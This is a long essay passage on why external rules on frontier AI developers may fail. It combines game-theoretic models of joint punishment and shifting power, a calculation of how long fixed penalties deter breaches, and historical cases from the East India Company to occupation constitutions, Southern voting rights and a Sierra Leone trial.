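Khan's evidence comes from flood embankments and cyclone shelters in Bangladesh. Transparency International Bangladesh, an anti-corruption group, estimated from a sample of climate projects that about 30% of the money disappeared. Khan and his colleagues compared projects that had high and low corruption but the same formal reporting and community meetings. The less corrupt projects had an immediate second use. For example, an embankment was also a road, or a shelter was also a school.

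The second use gave richer and better-connected villagers a reason to watch the work. They belonged to the same social circle as the contractors and could complain informally about poor cement, and officials responded when they protested. Projects that only poorer villagers monitored remained highly corrupt. The comparison suggests that publishing information achieves little unless it reaches someone with both a stake in the result and enough standing to act. It does not prove that the monitors made the difference, because a road may also have attracted better contractors or more attention from officials.

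For a frontier AI developer, the parties with comparable standing are its leading rivals, its compute suppliers, and its largest customers. Each may have reasons to want the developer to follow a safety rule, but each also earns or saves money by dealing with the developer.

### A developer, a rival, a cloud provider and a government

In a hypothetical case, a developer gains $40 million by releasing a model without a safety test that the law requires. A rival could remove the developer's models from its online store, a cloud provider could suspend the contract under which it rents chips to the developer, and a government could stop using the model in its offices. If all three act, the developer loses $200 million and withdraws the model. If even one keeps dealing with the developer, it finds ways to keep the model on sale.

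A withdrawal would help all three. The rival would win back customers, the provider would avoid legal claims from accident victims, and the government would avoid the public cost of accidents. The table compares, in millions of dollars, each outcome with one in which nobody acts.

| Party | Gain if the developer withdraws the model | Cost of acting | Result if all three act | Result if it acts but another does not |
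|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 50 | 20 | +30 | −20 |
| Cloud provider | 40 | 60 | −20 | −60 |
| Government | 90 | 30 | +60 | −30 |

The provider would lose $20 million even if the punishment worked, so it keeps the contract. The rival and the government know this, and they also know that if they acted without the provider, they would lose money and the punishment would fail. All three therefore keep dealing with the developer, although they would be $70 million better off in total if they all punished it.

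Now suppose chips are so scarce that the provider could rent the same ones to another customer for $35 million. Suspending the contract would then cost it $25 million instead of $60 million, and joint punishment would leave it $15 million better off. Each party now prefers to punish the developer if the other two will, so joint punishment is stable. A developer that expects to be punished for skipping the test will run it.

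Inaction is also stable, however, because a party that acts without the others loses money. Acting costs the provider $25 million whatever the others do and brings in $40 million only if both of them act, so it is worthwhile only if the provider is more than 62.5% sure that they will. The rival needs to be 40% sure and the government about 33%.

Suppose each party has a 75% chance of noticing the breach, independently of the others. When the provider notices it, the chance that both others have noticed is only 56%, so the provider does nothing. The others expect this and also do nothing. But if a public auditor announces that the developer skipped the test, all three know about the breach and know that the others know. Joint punishment then becomes stable, although each party stands to gain or lose the same amount as before.

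The developer can still copy Weingast's ruler and buy off one of its opponents. A payment of slightly more than $15 million would keep the provider out and leave the developer almost $25 million ahead. If any two opponents could force a withdrawal, the developer would have to pay off two of them. Even the cheapest pair, the provider and the rival, would cost more than $45 million, which is more than the developer gains from the breach. But the three opponents would need to agree on who should act, since each would prefer to let the other two bear the cost.

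### Why the defenders may not act

The rival in the example had run the safety test on its own models. If it skipped the test too, it might win back customers worth $50 million and save another $40 million. If nobody punished it, that would be much better than the $30 million it would gain from joint punishment. Khan thinks a rule cannot last when everyone at a given level of power wants to break it and only weaker people object. Repeated dealings can make this worse, because they help companies sustain a tacit agreement to ignore a rule as easily as one to uphold it. Rivals are more likely to police one another if they have already paid for compliance, or if they fear that one company's accident would bring harsh restrictions on all of them.

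Even companies that want a rule may be uneasy about a strong enforcer. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk, 2019) describes elites that need the state to discipline members who defect but must also deter it from abusing its power. Developers could face the same problem, because a regulator strong enough to stop a rival from cheating could also make demands that none of them likes. They might support the rule in public while lobbying for a regulator too weak to enforce it.

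Communication greatly improved joint resistance in the experiments, but competition law keeps companies from freely discussing whom to punish. In the United States and the European Union, competitors that agree to stop dealing with another company may be taking part in an illegal boycott, even if their motive is safety. A legislature can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring each supplier to stop serving a developer that is officially found to have broken the rules. Without that requirement, companies can still respond independently to a public finding, but they must infer from the finding alone what the others will do.

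That inference is difficult if the rule is vague. Suppose the law required only "reasonable precautions". The rival, the provider and the government might all know exactly what the developer had done and still disagree about whether it broke the rule. If the provider thought each of the others had a 75% chance of sharing its view, it would again be only 56% sure that both did, and would do nothing. But a precise rule is easier to evade. A legislature could keep the safety standard broad and make only the signal precise, for instance by requiring a named auditor to publish a pass or fail by a fixed date. Much would then depend on who appoints and pays the auditor.

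A self-enforcing rule may not protect everyone it affects. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, complains that theories of this kind start from voluntary cooperation and mutual gain and treat power as peripheral. American history lends his complaint some support. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, conclude that constitutional democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery. Enslaved people had no say in the arrangement, and its stability did not free them.

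This matters for AI because the people harmed by an unsafe model may not be the ones who can punish its developer. In Weingast's game, the groups that resist are defending their own wealth, but the cloud provider in the example cares about accidents only because victims could sue it. If a new law cut the provider's expected liability from $40 million to $20 million, it would keep the developer's contract and joint punishment would fail. A developer could therefore try to escape the safety rule by lobbying to limit cloud providers' liability, without changing the rule itself.

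## Why a constraint can fail when power is shifting

A cloud provider that can afford to drop a developer this year may depend on that developer for half its revenue three years later. Penalties that are large enough when a rule begins can become too small as the company grows, and both sides can often foresee the change. Researchers who study war call this a commitment problem, in which a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain.

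### Why the declining side may act early

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that know each other's strength should usually find a deal they both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may fight anyway if one of them is gaining strength. Once the rising state is stronger, it will demand better terms, and its opponent will have to accept them. The rising state would promise not to do this, since the promise might prevent a war now, but nobody could enforce the promise. The declining state may therefore attack while its chances are still good.

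The declining state in this argument fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. It may have this fear even if it understands the other side's intentions perfectly well, because the other side will have different options and incentives once it is stronger. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria could not have enforced the promise against a stronger Russia. Fearon thinks this reasoning made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it was enough to cause the war.

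A developer could accept a moderate licensing rule in good faith and still have good reason to fight it five years later, when the developer has more power. Legislators who expect this may break up the company or ban a product while they still can, even though both sides would have preferred the moderate rule if it could have lasted.

### Powell's condition

The political scientist Robert Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause this. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and legislation. In each of them, two parties divide a benefit that arrives every period and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either party can use force, law or some other form of power to secure a share for itself, but doing so destroys part of the benefit. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the condition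 under which bargaining fails:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Party 1 is gaining power. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each party could expect to secure by fighting now, and M₁(t+1) is what party 1 could secure by fighting one period later. δ is the weight the parties give to the next period, and B is the value of all present and future benefits. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the parties save by not fighting. If the shift exceeds the surplus, party 2 prefers to fight now.

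Suppose control over an AI service is worth $100 million a year, either in profit to the developer or in avoided harm to the government. Each side values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, so permanent control is worth $1 billion today. A full legal and political fight would destroy a tenth of that value and give the winner the rest. The government would have a 70% chance of winning, so fighting now is worth $630 million to it and $270 million to the developer. Avoiding the fight would save $100 million, which is the surplus the two sides could divide.

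If the developer's chance of winning will rise from 30% to 70% next year, it will then be able to secure $630 million by fighting. The most it can credibly offer the government now is all of this year's $100 million, plus the $370 million it could not take for itself next year, which is worth $333 million today. That total of $433 million is less than the $630 million the government can expect from a fight now. The two sides could agree if the developer's chance were going to rise to no more than about 46%. At 40%, for example, the developer could credibly offer $676 million.

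A rule can also disappear without a fight. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which each concession makes the party that receives it stronger. As long as small concessions change the odds only slightly, the two sides never fight. The stronger party keeps asking for a little more, and the other side never gains by fighting instead of giving in. A regulator might lose a rule this way by granting an exemption for research models, then one for small customers, and so on. Each exemption would look too minor to justify a court case. Fighting becomes likely when one concession would change the odds sharply, as losing a mountain pass does in war.

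### Whether shifts are large enough

Powell doubts that power often shifts as fast as his condition requires. In the 2004 article, he reports that differences in economic growth between countries seem too small to cause war through this mechanism. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he adds that a side facing a decline can spend more on weapons or other sources of power to slow it. Krainin (2015) disputes that the shift must be fast, arguing that slow but persistent shifts can also lead to preventive war, sometimes after a delay.

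Companies can grow much faster than countries, which makes the condition easier to meet for AI. But doubling a company's revenue does not double its chance of defeating a government, so growth figures alone are not enough to establish that the condition holds.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that preventive war requires some uncertainty about whether power is about to shift, because the threat of war would deter a fully visible military build-up. By this reasoning, outsiders should find it easier to bargain over a new data centre, which takes time to build and is hard to hide, than over a sudden improvement in a model's abilities that only the developer knows about.

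The rising party can sometimes solve the problem by limiting its own future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points to states that create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. Fearon notes that the declining side could also solve it, if it could commit to fighting as hard later as it would now. A legislature might try this by funding ten years of a regulator's litigation in advance, but a later legislature could usually take the money back.

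Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might reassure rival states that fear what it would do with very powerful AI. They note that a government's aims can change, because different people take office or because power changes those already there. A chief executive's promise has the same weakness. They also warn that if AI brings massive economic growth, sums that are very large today might come to seem trivial. That would seriously weaken any rule that relies on a fixed fine.

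### How long a fixed penalty lasts

The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how quickly growth can undo a rule. It does not predict how long any actual law will last. A company keeps a rule as long as c, the yearly cost of complying, is below k, the expected loss from breaking it. That loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

At the start, c is $25 million and k is $100 million. The cost of complying doubles every year because the rule holds back a business that is doubling, while the expected loss grows by 10% a year. After one year the company compares $50 million with $110 million, and after two years $100 million with $121 million. Early in the third year the two are equal, at about $125 million, and from then on breaking the rule pays. In general, the rule lasts for:

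T = ln(k₀/c₀) / ln(g_c/g_k)

Here k₀ and c₀ are the starting values, and g_k and g_c are the factors by which they grow each year. With these figures, T is ln 4 divided by ln(2/1.1), or about 2.3 years.

Doubling the initial fine adds only 14 months, and multiplying it by ten adds less than four years. Tying the fine to the company's revenue is much more effective, because k then doubles along with c, but only if the chance of being caught stays the same. If the regulator's staff does not grow while the activity it must inspect doubles every year, that chance may halve each year. The larger fines and the falling risk of paying them then cancel out, so k stays at $100 million and the rule lasts exactly two years. That is slightly less time than in the original case, where the fine barely grew but inspection kept pace with activity.

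| Penalty | Enforcement staff | Yearly change in k | How long the rule lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 10% a year | Keeps up with the company | +10% | 2.3 years |
| Twice as large at the start, then grows 10% a year | Keeps up with the company | +10% | 3.5 years |
| Grows 10% a year | Stays the same size | −45% | 1.1 years |
| Scales with revenue | Stays the same size | 0% | 2 years |
| Scales with revenue | Grows 50% a year | +50% | 4.8 years |
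| Scales with revenue | Keeps up with the company | +100% | As long as these rates continue |

The calculation leaves out anything that would make compliance cheaper, such as better testing tools. If c grew no faster than k, even a fixed fine could last. The calculation also includes no punishment other than the fine. Suspending the service would cost the company more as its business grew, because it would lose that business. But suspension would also become politically harder for the regulator, since more people would depend on the service.

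### When outsiders gain power

A company can lose bargaining power as it grows. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the obsolescing bargain between a foreign company and the government of the country where it invests. Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain this bargain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004). Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries and has skills that the government lacks, so it gets generous terms. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot move it. Local firms may learn to do the same work, and large profits flowing abroad make the original terms look worse to the government, which then raises taxes, adds conditions or seizes the mine.

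This is the commitment problem with the roles reversed, because here the government cannot commit to keeping today's terms. It is closely related to what economists call the hold-up problem. Companies that foresee it may refuse to invest or try to protect themselves. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal argue in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* that it gives companies an incentive to influence the host country's politics by whatever means they have. A treaty that stops the government from changing the terms can also solve the problem, but it removes the leverage that an outside designer would want to keep.

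Researchers first used Vernon's model to explain the nationalisations of the early 1970s, but even in mining the outcome depended on what companies did beforehand. Eden and colleagues recount Theodore Moran's study of Chilean copper. When Chile nationalised the industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances at home and abroad, recovered nearly the full value of its investments. Anaconda, also American, had no allies in Chile and received nothing.

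The model does much worse in manufacturing, where plants are smaller and easier to move and know-how is harder to copy. A company that keeps bringing in new technology also gives the government a reason to keep treating it well. In Mexico, foreign car makers even gained power after they arrived. The government was strongest while the companies still wanted access to its market, but they later built ties to local suppliers and dealers, and the country relied on them for further technology.

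An AI developer resembles both the mine and the car plant in some ways. A data centre is expensive and cannot easily be moved, so once it is built, a government that can withdraw its permits or power supply gains leverage over the company. A trained model is a file that the company can copy to another country much faster than it can build a data centre. If hospitals and ministries have come to rely on that model, the developer is in the position of the Mexican car makers. Vernon's pattern is therefore more likely to apply to a company that has committed most of its computing capacity to one country than to one that rents capacity in many.

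### Parliament and the East India Company

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, compares the power of today's technology giants with that of the East India Company in the early nineteenth century, when the Company had its own army. But by then a British government board had been supervising the Company for years. How that board came about is a useful test of where control over a powerful company comes from.

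The East India Company was a trading business with a royal charter. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which made it a territorial power. By 1772, military spending, a famine in Bengal and a credit crisis in London had left it unable to pay its debts, and it asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and limited its dividends until it repaid the loan. That year, the Regulating Act also created a governor-general and a council of four to rule Bengal, named the first holders of these posts, and required the Company's directors to show ministers their correspondence about governing India.

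The new arrangement worked badly. The governor-general, Warren Hastings, had only one vote on the council, and a hostile majority blocked him for two years. Ministers in London had trouble controlling him too. By 1782 the Company had repaid the loan. That year the House of Commons called for Hastings's recall and the directors agreed, but the Company's shareholders overruled them.

Wars in India soon drained the Company's finances again, and in 1783 it came back to Parliament for relief. The politician Charles James Fox proposed handing the Company over to commissioners chosen by Parliament. His bill passed the Commons, but the Company campaigned against it, and the House of Lords rejected it after George III made his opposition known. The India Act of 1784, which William Pitt introduced after consulting the Company, was less ambitious. It set up a government board with authority over the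 Company's political, military and tax affairs in India, and stopped shareholders from overturning decisions the board had approved. The Company kept its trade and most of its appointments. The board lasted until 1858, when the Crown took over the government of India.

The sequence suggests that debt mattered a great deal. Parliament passed both laws after the Company had asked for money, and the shareholders defied the Commons in between, when the Company no longer owed the government the loan. But debt alone does not explain why the second law worked better, because the 1784 Act also removed the power that the shareholders had used, which the 1773 Act had left them. Parliament had other leverage too, since the Company's trading monopoly rested on a charter that needed periodic renewal, and its position in India depended partly on the Royal Navy. Most plausibly, debt gave ministers the opportunity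 to act, and the law helped them keep control after the emergency. Khan, who prefers modest rules that powerful groups can tolerate, could also point out that Pitt's compromise lasted while Fox's bolder plan never took effect.

Frontier AI developers also need a great deal of outside money, but a government gains this kind of leverage only if it provides the money. Private investors who rescued a developer would be more likely to ask for a return than for safety tests.

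### Whether to act early or wait

People who want to constrain AI developers disagree about when to try. Some would act now, while governments are still strong relative to the companies. If compliance costs are rising faster than penalties, each year of delay shortens the time a given rule will work. Companies also have less reason to fight a rule while the business it restricts is small.

Politicians sometimes act on this logic. Powell describes research by Rui de Figueiredo, who argued that a party that holds office but expects to lose it for a long time protects its policies with procedural obstacles, even though these make the policies harder for its own side to adjust. De Figueiredo found that, in American states, fiscal conservatives in a weak political position were significantly more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending. Powell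 considers the direct evidence for his own mechanism strongest in this setting, where one election can transfer power. De Figueiredo's finding shows that people try to bind their successors, but it does not show that they succeed.

An early rule also has to address harms that nobody yet sees clearly. The philosopher David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980: a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and by the time they understand those effects, the technology is hard to change. A statute that regulates the wrong thing could use up political support and give companies a reason to organise against regulation.

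Chatham House, a policy institute in London, considers binding international coordination on many aspects of AI close to impossible at present, because governments want growth and rivals do not trust one another. It argues that a crisis could change that by weakening vetoes and forcing quick decisions. It cites the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international nuclear safety norms, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stronger capital requirements for banks. Both examples are crises that led to rules, so they cannot show how often crises do. Chatham House does not recommend simply waiting for a crisis, and warns that although a crisis often produces governance of some kind, the quality depends heavily on preparation.

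Support after a crisis is also likely to fade. Powell discusses a model by Acemoglu and Robinson in which the rich can threaten a coup only during an economic downturn. A promise of years of low taxes does not satisfy them, because they know they will lose that threat when the economy recovers. Campaigners would be in a similar position after a serious AI accident. They should prefer a statute that takes effect at once to a company's promise of ten years of restraint, since the company could break the promise once the public stopped paying attention.

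Even a statute would add little time if it only raised the penalty. In the durability calculation, a crisis that tripled k would make the rule hold 1.8 years longer. To make it hold longer than that, legislators would have to use the crisis to change the growth rates, for example by tying fines to revenue and the regulator's budget to the size of the industry.

The kind of crisis also matters. In 1772 the Company ran out of money, which weakened it just as Parliament's interest in controlling it grew. An accident caused by an AI model might turn the public against a developer that was still rich and had customers who depended on it. The Regulating Act also supports Chatham House's warning about preparation, because Parliament wrote the Act during an emergency and needed another eleven years, and a second financial crisis, to correct it.

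## What happened to institutions imposed from outside

An occupying army can write rules for a country much faster than Parliament did for the East India Company, because nobody there can stop it. But the army usually leaves eventually, and the years afterward show whether its rules can last without the force that imposed them.

Constitutions imposed by occupiers are a useful comparison for AI regulation because occupiers begin much stronger than the people they constrain. If their rules fail anyway, the occupiers' initial weakness cannot be the reason. The cases differ in that AI regulators have no armies, and the collapse of a constitution does far more damage than the collapse of a licensing rule.

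### Constitutions written under occupation

*Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2008) provides the broadest evidence. It examines about 1,600 disputes between states since 1816 and identifies 107 military occupations in 59 countries, excluding colonies, partial occupations and missions under United Nations authority. Only 26 of these occupations led to a new constitution while foreign troops were present or within three years of their departure. Some led to several, for a total of 42.

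These constitutions had a life expectancy of about 13 years, compared with 17 for constitutions in general. A shorter note by the same three scholars, *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue* (2008), excluded the years when the occupier was still present, which reduced the life expectancy to five years.

Elkins and colleagues explain this with Weingast's idea that a constitution lasts when those who could break it expect others to resist together. An occupier makes such resistance less likely to develop, because people who expect a foreign army to punish violations have little reason to organise to do so themselves. When the army leaves, they have had no practice. Elkins and colleagues give Cuba as one example. After the Spanish-American War of 1898, the United States insisted on a right to intervene if Cuba's democratic institutions failed, and the Cuban constitution of 1902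 included it. Cuban factions then refused to compromise, because each hoped to bring the Americans in on its own side.

The gap between 13 and 17 years is weaker evidence than it looks. The same researchers found that defeat in war raises the chance of a new constitution by about half, whether or not an occupation follows. Occupied countries would therefore have replaced their constitutions unusually often even if no foreigner had helped write them.

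Their definition also includes constitutions that no occupier wanted. Mexico's of 1867 came from republicans who had just driven out the French, and Albania's of 1946 came from communists who had fought the Germans. Seven of the 42 constitutions lasted more than 20 years after the occupation ended. Local politicians adopted four of those seven, including Mexico's and Albania's, only after the foreign troops had left. The constitutions that occupiers imposed may therefore have done worse than the average suggests.

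An imposed constitution can also last because the occupation never ends. Hungary's 1949 constitution lasted 40 years, and Soviet troops were in the country throughout.

### Japan and Iraq

Japan's constitution seems at first the clearest case of a foreign document that lasted. In February 1946 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, rejected a Japanese draft that left sovereignty with the emperor and gave his staff a week to write another. Their text made the people sovereign, kept the emperor as a figurehead and, in Article 9, renounced war and armed forces.

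Japanese officials had more influence on the 1946 constitution than this suggests. They removed a clause that would have made the state the ultimate owner of all land, and they won a second chamber of parliament. The Japanese and American governments both hid how much the Americans had written. Elkins and colleagues compared the rights in the 1946 text with those in 63 constitutions and found that Japan's 1889 constitution was the closest match and the American one was sixth.

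They argue that Japan's constitution lasted because conservatives cared most about keeping the emperor and the left cared most about Article 9. If either side had reopened the bargain, it might have lost the part it valued. An amendment also needs two-thirds of each house of parliament and then a referendum. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party governed almost without interruption from 1955 but could not reach two-thirds, while the Socialists could block amendments but not pass their own.

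The public also enforced the bargain at least once. In 1960 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi pushed a revised security treaty with the United States through parliament while the opposition was absent. Mass protests followed and he resigned. The protesters had punished him for how he acted, but the treaty survived.

Land reform probably mattered too, although it plays little part in this explanation. Under American orders, the Japanese government bought most rented farmland at fixed prices and sold it to the tenants. Inflation soon made the landlords' compensation almost worthless. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46% to about 10% within a few years. Landlords lost income they might have used to fight the new order, and millions of families gained land they might have lost if the old order had returned.

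The new owners had less reason to defend the constitution as a whole. Many of them became loyal supporters of the Liberal Democrats, the party that wanted to amend it. Land reform therefore helps explain why the old rural elite did not return, but does little to explain why Article 9 survived.

American forces have stayed in Japan since the occupation ended in 1952, and Elkins and colleagues suggest that American protection may have helped to preserve the constitution. If so, it probably made Article 9 easier to keep, since a country with a powerful ally can more easily do without a large army of its own. The protection did not work by punishing breaches, because the United States was itself urging Japan to rearm by the early 1950s, only a few years after its officers had drafted the article.

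Japan created its Self-Defense Forces in 1954, and in 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted Article 9 of its constitution to let them help defend an ally under attack. In 2025 the article was still unamended, but it restricted governments much less than it once had.

Iraq's 2005 constitution had several apparent advantages over Japan's. Iraqis played a larger and more open part in writing it, although American officials were heavily involved, and about 79% of voters approved it in a referendum. It was also less American in content. Of 191 constitutions in force at the time, the American one ranked 176th in how closely its rights matched Iraq's.

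The underlying bargain was much weaker. More than two-thirds of voters in two mainly Sunni provinces rejected the constitution, and the same result in a third province would have blocked it. Elkins and colleagues point out that the constitution postponed dividing oil revenue until after an election that Shia parties were sure to win, which gave Sunnis little reason to defend it. With oil, a group could also hope to support itself without any constitutional bargain.

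The occupiers had made this worse in 2003 by dissolving the army and dismissing many members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party. A large number of Sunnis lost jobs and status, but many of them kept weapons, training and contacts, and so kept what Khan calls holding power.

In 2008, Elkins and colleagues thought that Iraq's constitution had dim prospects and that Japan's was likely to be amended within a few years. Both forecasts now look wrong. Iraq's constitution survived the American withdrawal of 2011 and the Islamic State's seizure of much of the country in 2014, and it was still in force in 2025. But large parts of it had never operated. Parliament had not created the second chamber the constitution requires, and a referendum on the disputed region of Kirkuk, due by the end of 2007, had not taken place. The largest Shia, Sunni and Kurdish parties have continued to share the ministries among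 themselves, along with the jobs and money that ministries control.

Afghanistan's 2004 constitution had no such support once foreign troops left. It lasted 17 years and collapsed in August 2021, when the Taliban took Kabul during the final weeks of the American withdrawal.

### Voting rights in the American South

In the American South, an outside authority imposed a rule, stopped enforcing it, and enforced it again almost a century later. This allows a comparison of the same places with and without enforcement.

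In 1867, two years after the Civil War, Congress put ten Southern states under military rule and required them to let Black men vote. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, barred every state from denying the vote because of race. These rules had large effects while soldiers and federal prosecutors enforced them. Roughly 2,000 Black men held public office during this period, known as Reconstruction, including 16 in Congress.

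Most white Southern leaders never accepted the change. Armed groups murdered and intimidated Black voters, and Northern interest in protecting them faded after an economic depression began in 1873. By April 1877 the only Republican state governments left in the South were in Louisiana and South Carolina, and soldiers were guarding both. President Rutherford Hayes ordered the soldiers back to their barracks that month, and both governments fell within weeks.

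Black men lost the vote gradually. Many continued to vote through the 1880s despite fraud and violence. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill for federal supervision of elections, but the Senate dropped it. That year Mississippi adopted a new constitution with a poll tax and a literacy test that officials could apply as they pleased, and by 1908 the other Southern states had found similar methods. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

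The Fifteenth Amendment remained in the Constitution, but the Southern states evaded its wording and the federal government let them. In 1903 the Supreme Court heard the case of Jackson Giles, a Black man in Alabama whom officials had refused to register to vote. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that if the white population was determined to keep Black people from voting, a court order adding names to the register would achieve nothing. He told Giles to look to the state's people or to the political branches of government for help.

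Congress had also let the planters keep their land. In January 1865 General William Sherman had set aside a strip of the Atlantic coast for freed families, and about 40,000 people settled there. But President Andrew Johnson returned most of the land to its former owners. Most Black families in the countryside then worked for landowners who opposed their right to vote and could evict them for using it.

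The Voting Rights Act of 1965 restored federal enforcement. It suspended literacy tests in places with a record of low registration or turnout, allowed federal examiners to register voters, and required those places to get federal approval before changing any election rule. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7% in 1965 to about 60% in 1967.

Political power had shifted before Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Millions of Black Southerners had moved to Northern cities, where politicians needed their votes, and the civil rights movement had shown that it could cause serious disruption through boycotts and demonstrations. The Act therefore shows what enforcement can do when it has strong political support. Even so, Black voter registration in Mississippi rose too fast for gradual changes in attitudes or wealth to explain it.

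In 2013, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Shelby County v. Holder* to strike down the formula that determined which places needed approval. The requirement remained in the statute but no longer applied to the places the formula had covered. Texas immediately put into effect a photo identification law that a federal court had blocked under the old system. North Carolina soon passed a law that cut early voting and tightened identification rules. Civil rights groups sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court struck down the North Carolina law's main provisions because it found that legislators had deliberately targeted Black voters.

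Black registration did not collapse after *Shelby County* as it had after 1890, probably in part because Black Southerners now had elected officials, lawyers and national organisations, which their great-grandparents had lacked or lost. But the decision was a much milder test than the federal withdrawal of 1877, because it removed only one form of federal enforcement.

### French reforms in Germany

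French armies occupied much of western and northern Germany between 1792 and 1815. They introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law, abolished the guilds that controlled entry to many trades, and attacked the feudal rights of landlords. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) uses these reforms to examine whether institutions designed by outsiders can benefit an economy.

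One study compared 19 German territories, eight of which the French had controlled for three to 19 years. It measured prosperity mainly by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. West of the River Elbe, this share was about 8% in both groups in 1750. By 1900 it was 44% in the territories the French had occupied and 36% in the others.

Acemoglu and colleagues' main estimate implies that 19 years of French rule added 12 percentage points by 1900, but the margin of error includes no effect. They say the positive effects are statistically significant only in some versions of their analysis. They are more confident that the reforms did no lasting harm, which is enough to challenge the view that radical reforms imposed from outside can never succeed.

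In *The French revolution and German industrialization* (2016), Kopsidis and Bromley reply that many of the dates behind this analysis are wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues had calculated that by 1850 the reforms had been in force for an average of 32 years in the occupied territories and 16 in the unoccupied ones west of the Elbe. Kopsidis and Bromley corrected 31 of the 57 dates they examined and stopped counting the abolition of serfdom as a separate reform. This changed the averages to 33 and 28.5, and the average for unoccupied territories east of the Elbe was 32. On these dates, the occupied territories had hardly any head start, and Kopsidis and Bromley think coal better explains later industrial growth.

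Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, adds that western Prussia was already more developed than the east before the French came. The French mostly occupied the west, so a simple comparison of occupied and unoccupied areas overstates the benefit of their rule. Using data on 447 Prussian counties, Edwards found no lasting benefit from French rule after accounting for regional differences.

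The claim that French reforms made Germany richer is therefore doubtful. The two sides agree more than their argument suggests on the separate question of whether the reforms lasted. The abolition of the guilds is the easiest reform to follow. Where the table gives two dates for its return, the earlier is from Kopsidis and Bromley and the later from Acemoglu and colleagues.

| Territory | Years of French rule | Ruler after 1815 | What happened to the abolition of guilds |
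|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland | 19 | Prussia | Lasted from 1795 |
| Westphalia | 6 | Prussia | Lasted from 1809 |
| Brunswick | 6 | Former dynasty | Reversed, then returned in 1821 or 1864 |
| Hesse-Kassel | 6 | Former dynasty | Reversed, then returned in 1834 or 1869 |
| Hanover | 3 | Former dynasty | Reversed, then returned in 1848 or 1869 |

The reform survived in Westphalia but failed in Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel after the same six years of occupation, so the difference came from who took over, not from how long the occupation lasted. Prussia, which took over Westphalia, had abolished guild restrictions in its own territory in 1810 and had no reason to bring them back. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the dynasties returning to Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel relied on the old institutions to support their claim to rule.

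In the Rhineland, the civil code lasted until all of Germany adopted a common code in 1900. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this largely to a new local elite that had risen under the reforms and fought to keep them. They record that the code lapsed in 1815 in Westphalia, which also passed to Prussia. Kopsidis and Bromley disagree, because they think Prussian law by then had much the same economic effect. If the code did lapse there, a sympathetic new ruler was enough to preserve the abolition of guilds, but the code also needed local defenders.

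Old elites could also turn the reforms to their own use. Kopsidis and Bromley describe how nobles in the German states allied to France relabelled their feudal dues as ordinary private property, which the new code protected. Napoleon accepted this because he wanted their support. In the Grand Duchy of Berg, which the French controlled directly, landlords and local officials ignored an 1811 decree that abolished the lords' commercial privileges. These examples weaken the suggestion by Acemoglu and colleagues that French reforms succeeded because they were so radical, an explanation for which they admit they have no direct evidence.

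### A randomised trial in Sierra Leone

In all these cases, occupied places differ from others in ways that historians can only partly measure. A randomised trial avoids this problem. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) reports one from Sierra Leone, where a civil war had ended in 2002 and chiefs and older men dominated village decisions.

A programme called GoBifo, or "move forward" in the Krio language, offered each village grants totalling about $4,700 for projects the village chose itself. In return, villages had to involve women and young people. For example, one of the three signatories to the village bank account had to be a woman. Facilitators helped run village meetings for about four years. The researchers randomly assigned half of 236 villages to the programme.

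The villages that took part ended up with better local facilities and somewhat more economic activity. After the programme ended, the researchers gave all 236 villages new decisions to make, to test whether those that had taken part now made decisions differently. In one case, each village received vouchers for building materials that it could use only if it raised some money of its own. The researchers observed who attended the meetings, who spoke and how the village decided. They found no lasting change in the role of women and young people, or in villages' ability to act together.

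The researchers wrote down which outcomes they would test before looking at the data. Otherwise, they could have picked a few of the many outcomes they measured to report either that the programme strengthened village institutions or that it damaged them.

In a follow-up 11 years after the programme began, the same researchers and Maarten Voors found large, lasting gains in local facilities and trade, and modest improvements in institutions. The programme therefore had some effect on who makes decisions, but the effect was small for such an intensive effort, and the programme had not changed the chiefs' powers over land and local justice.

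### Other explanations for failure

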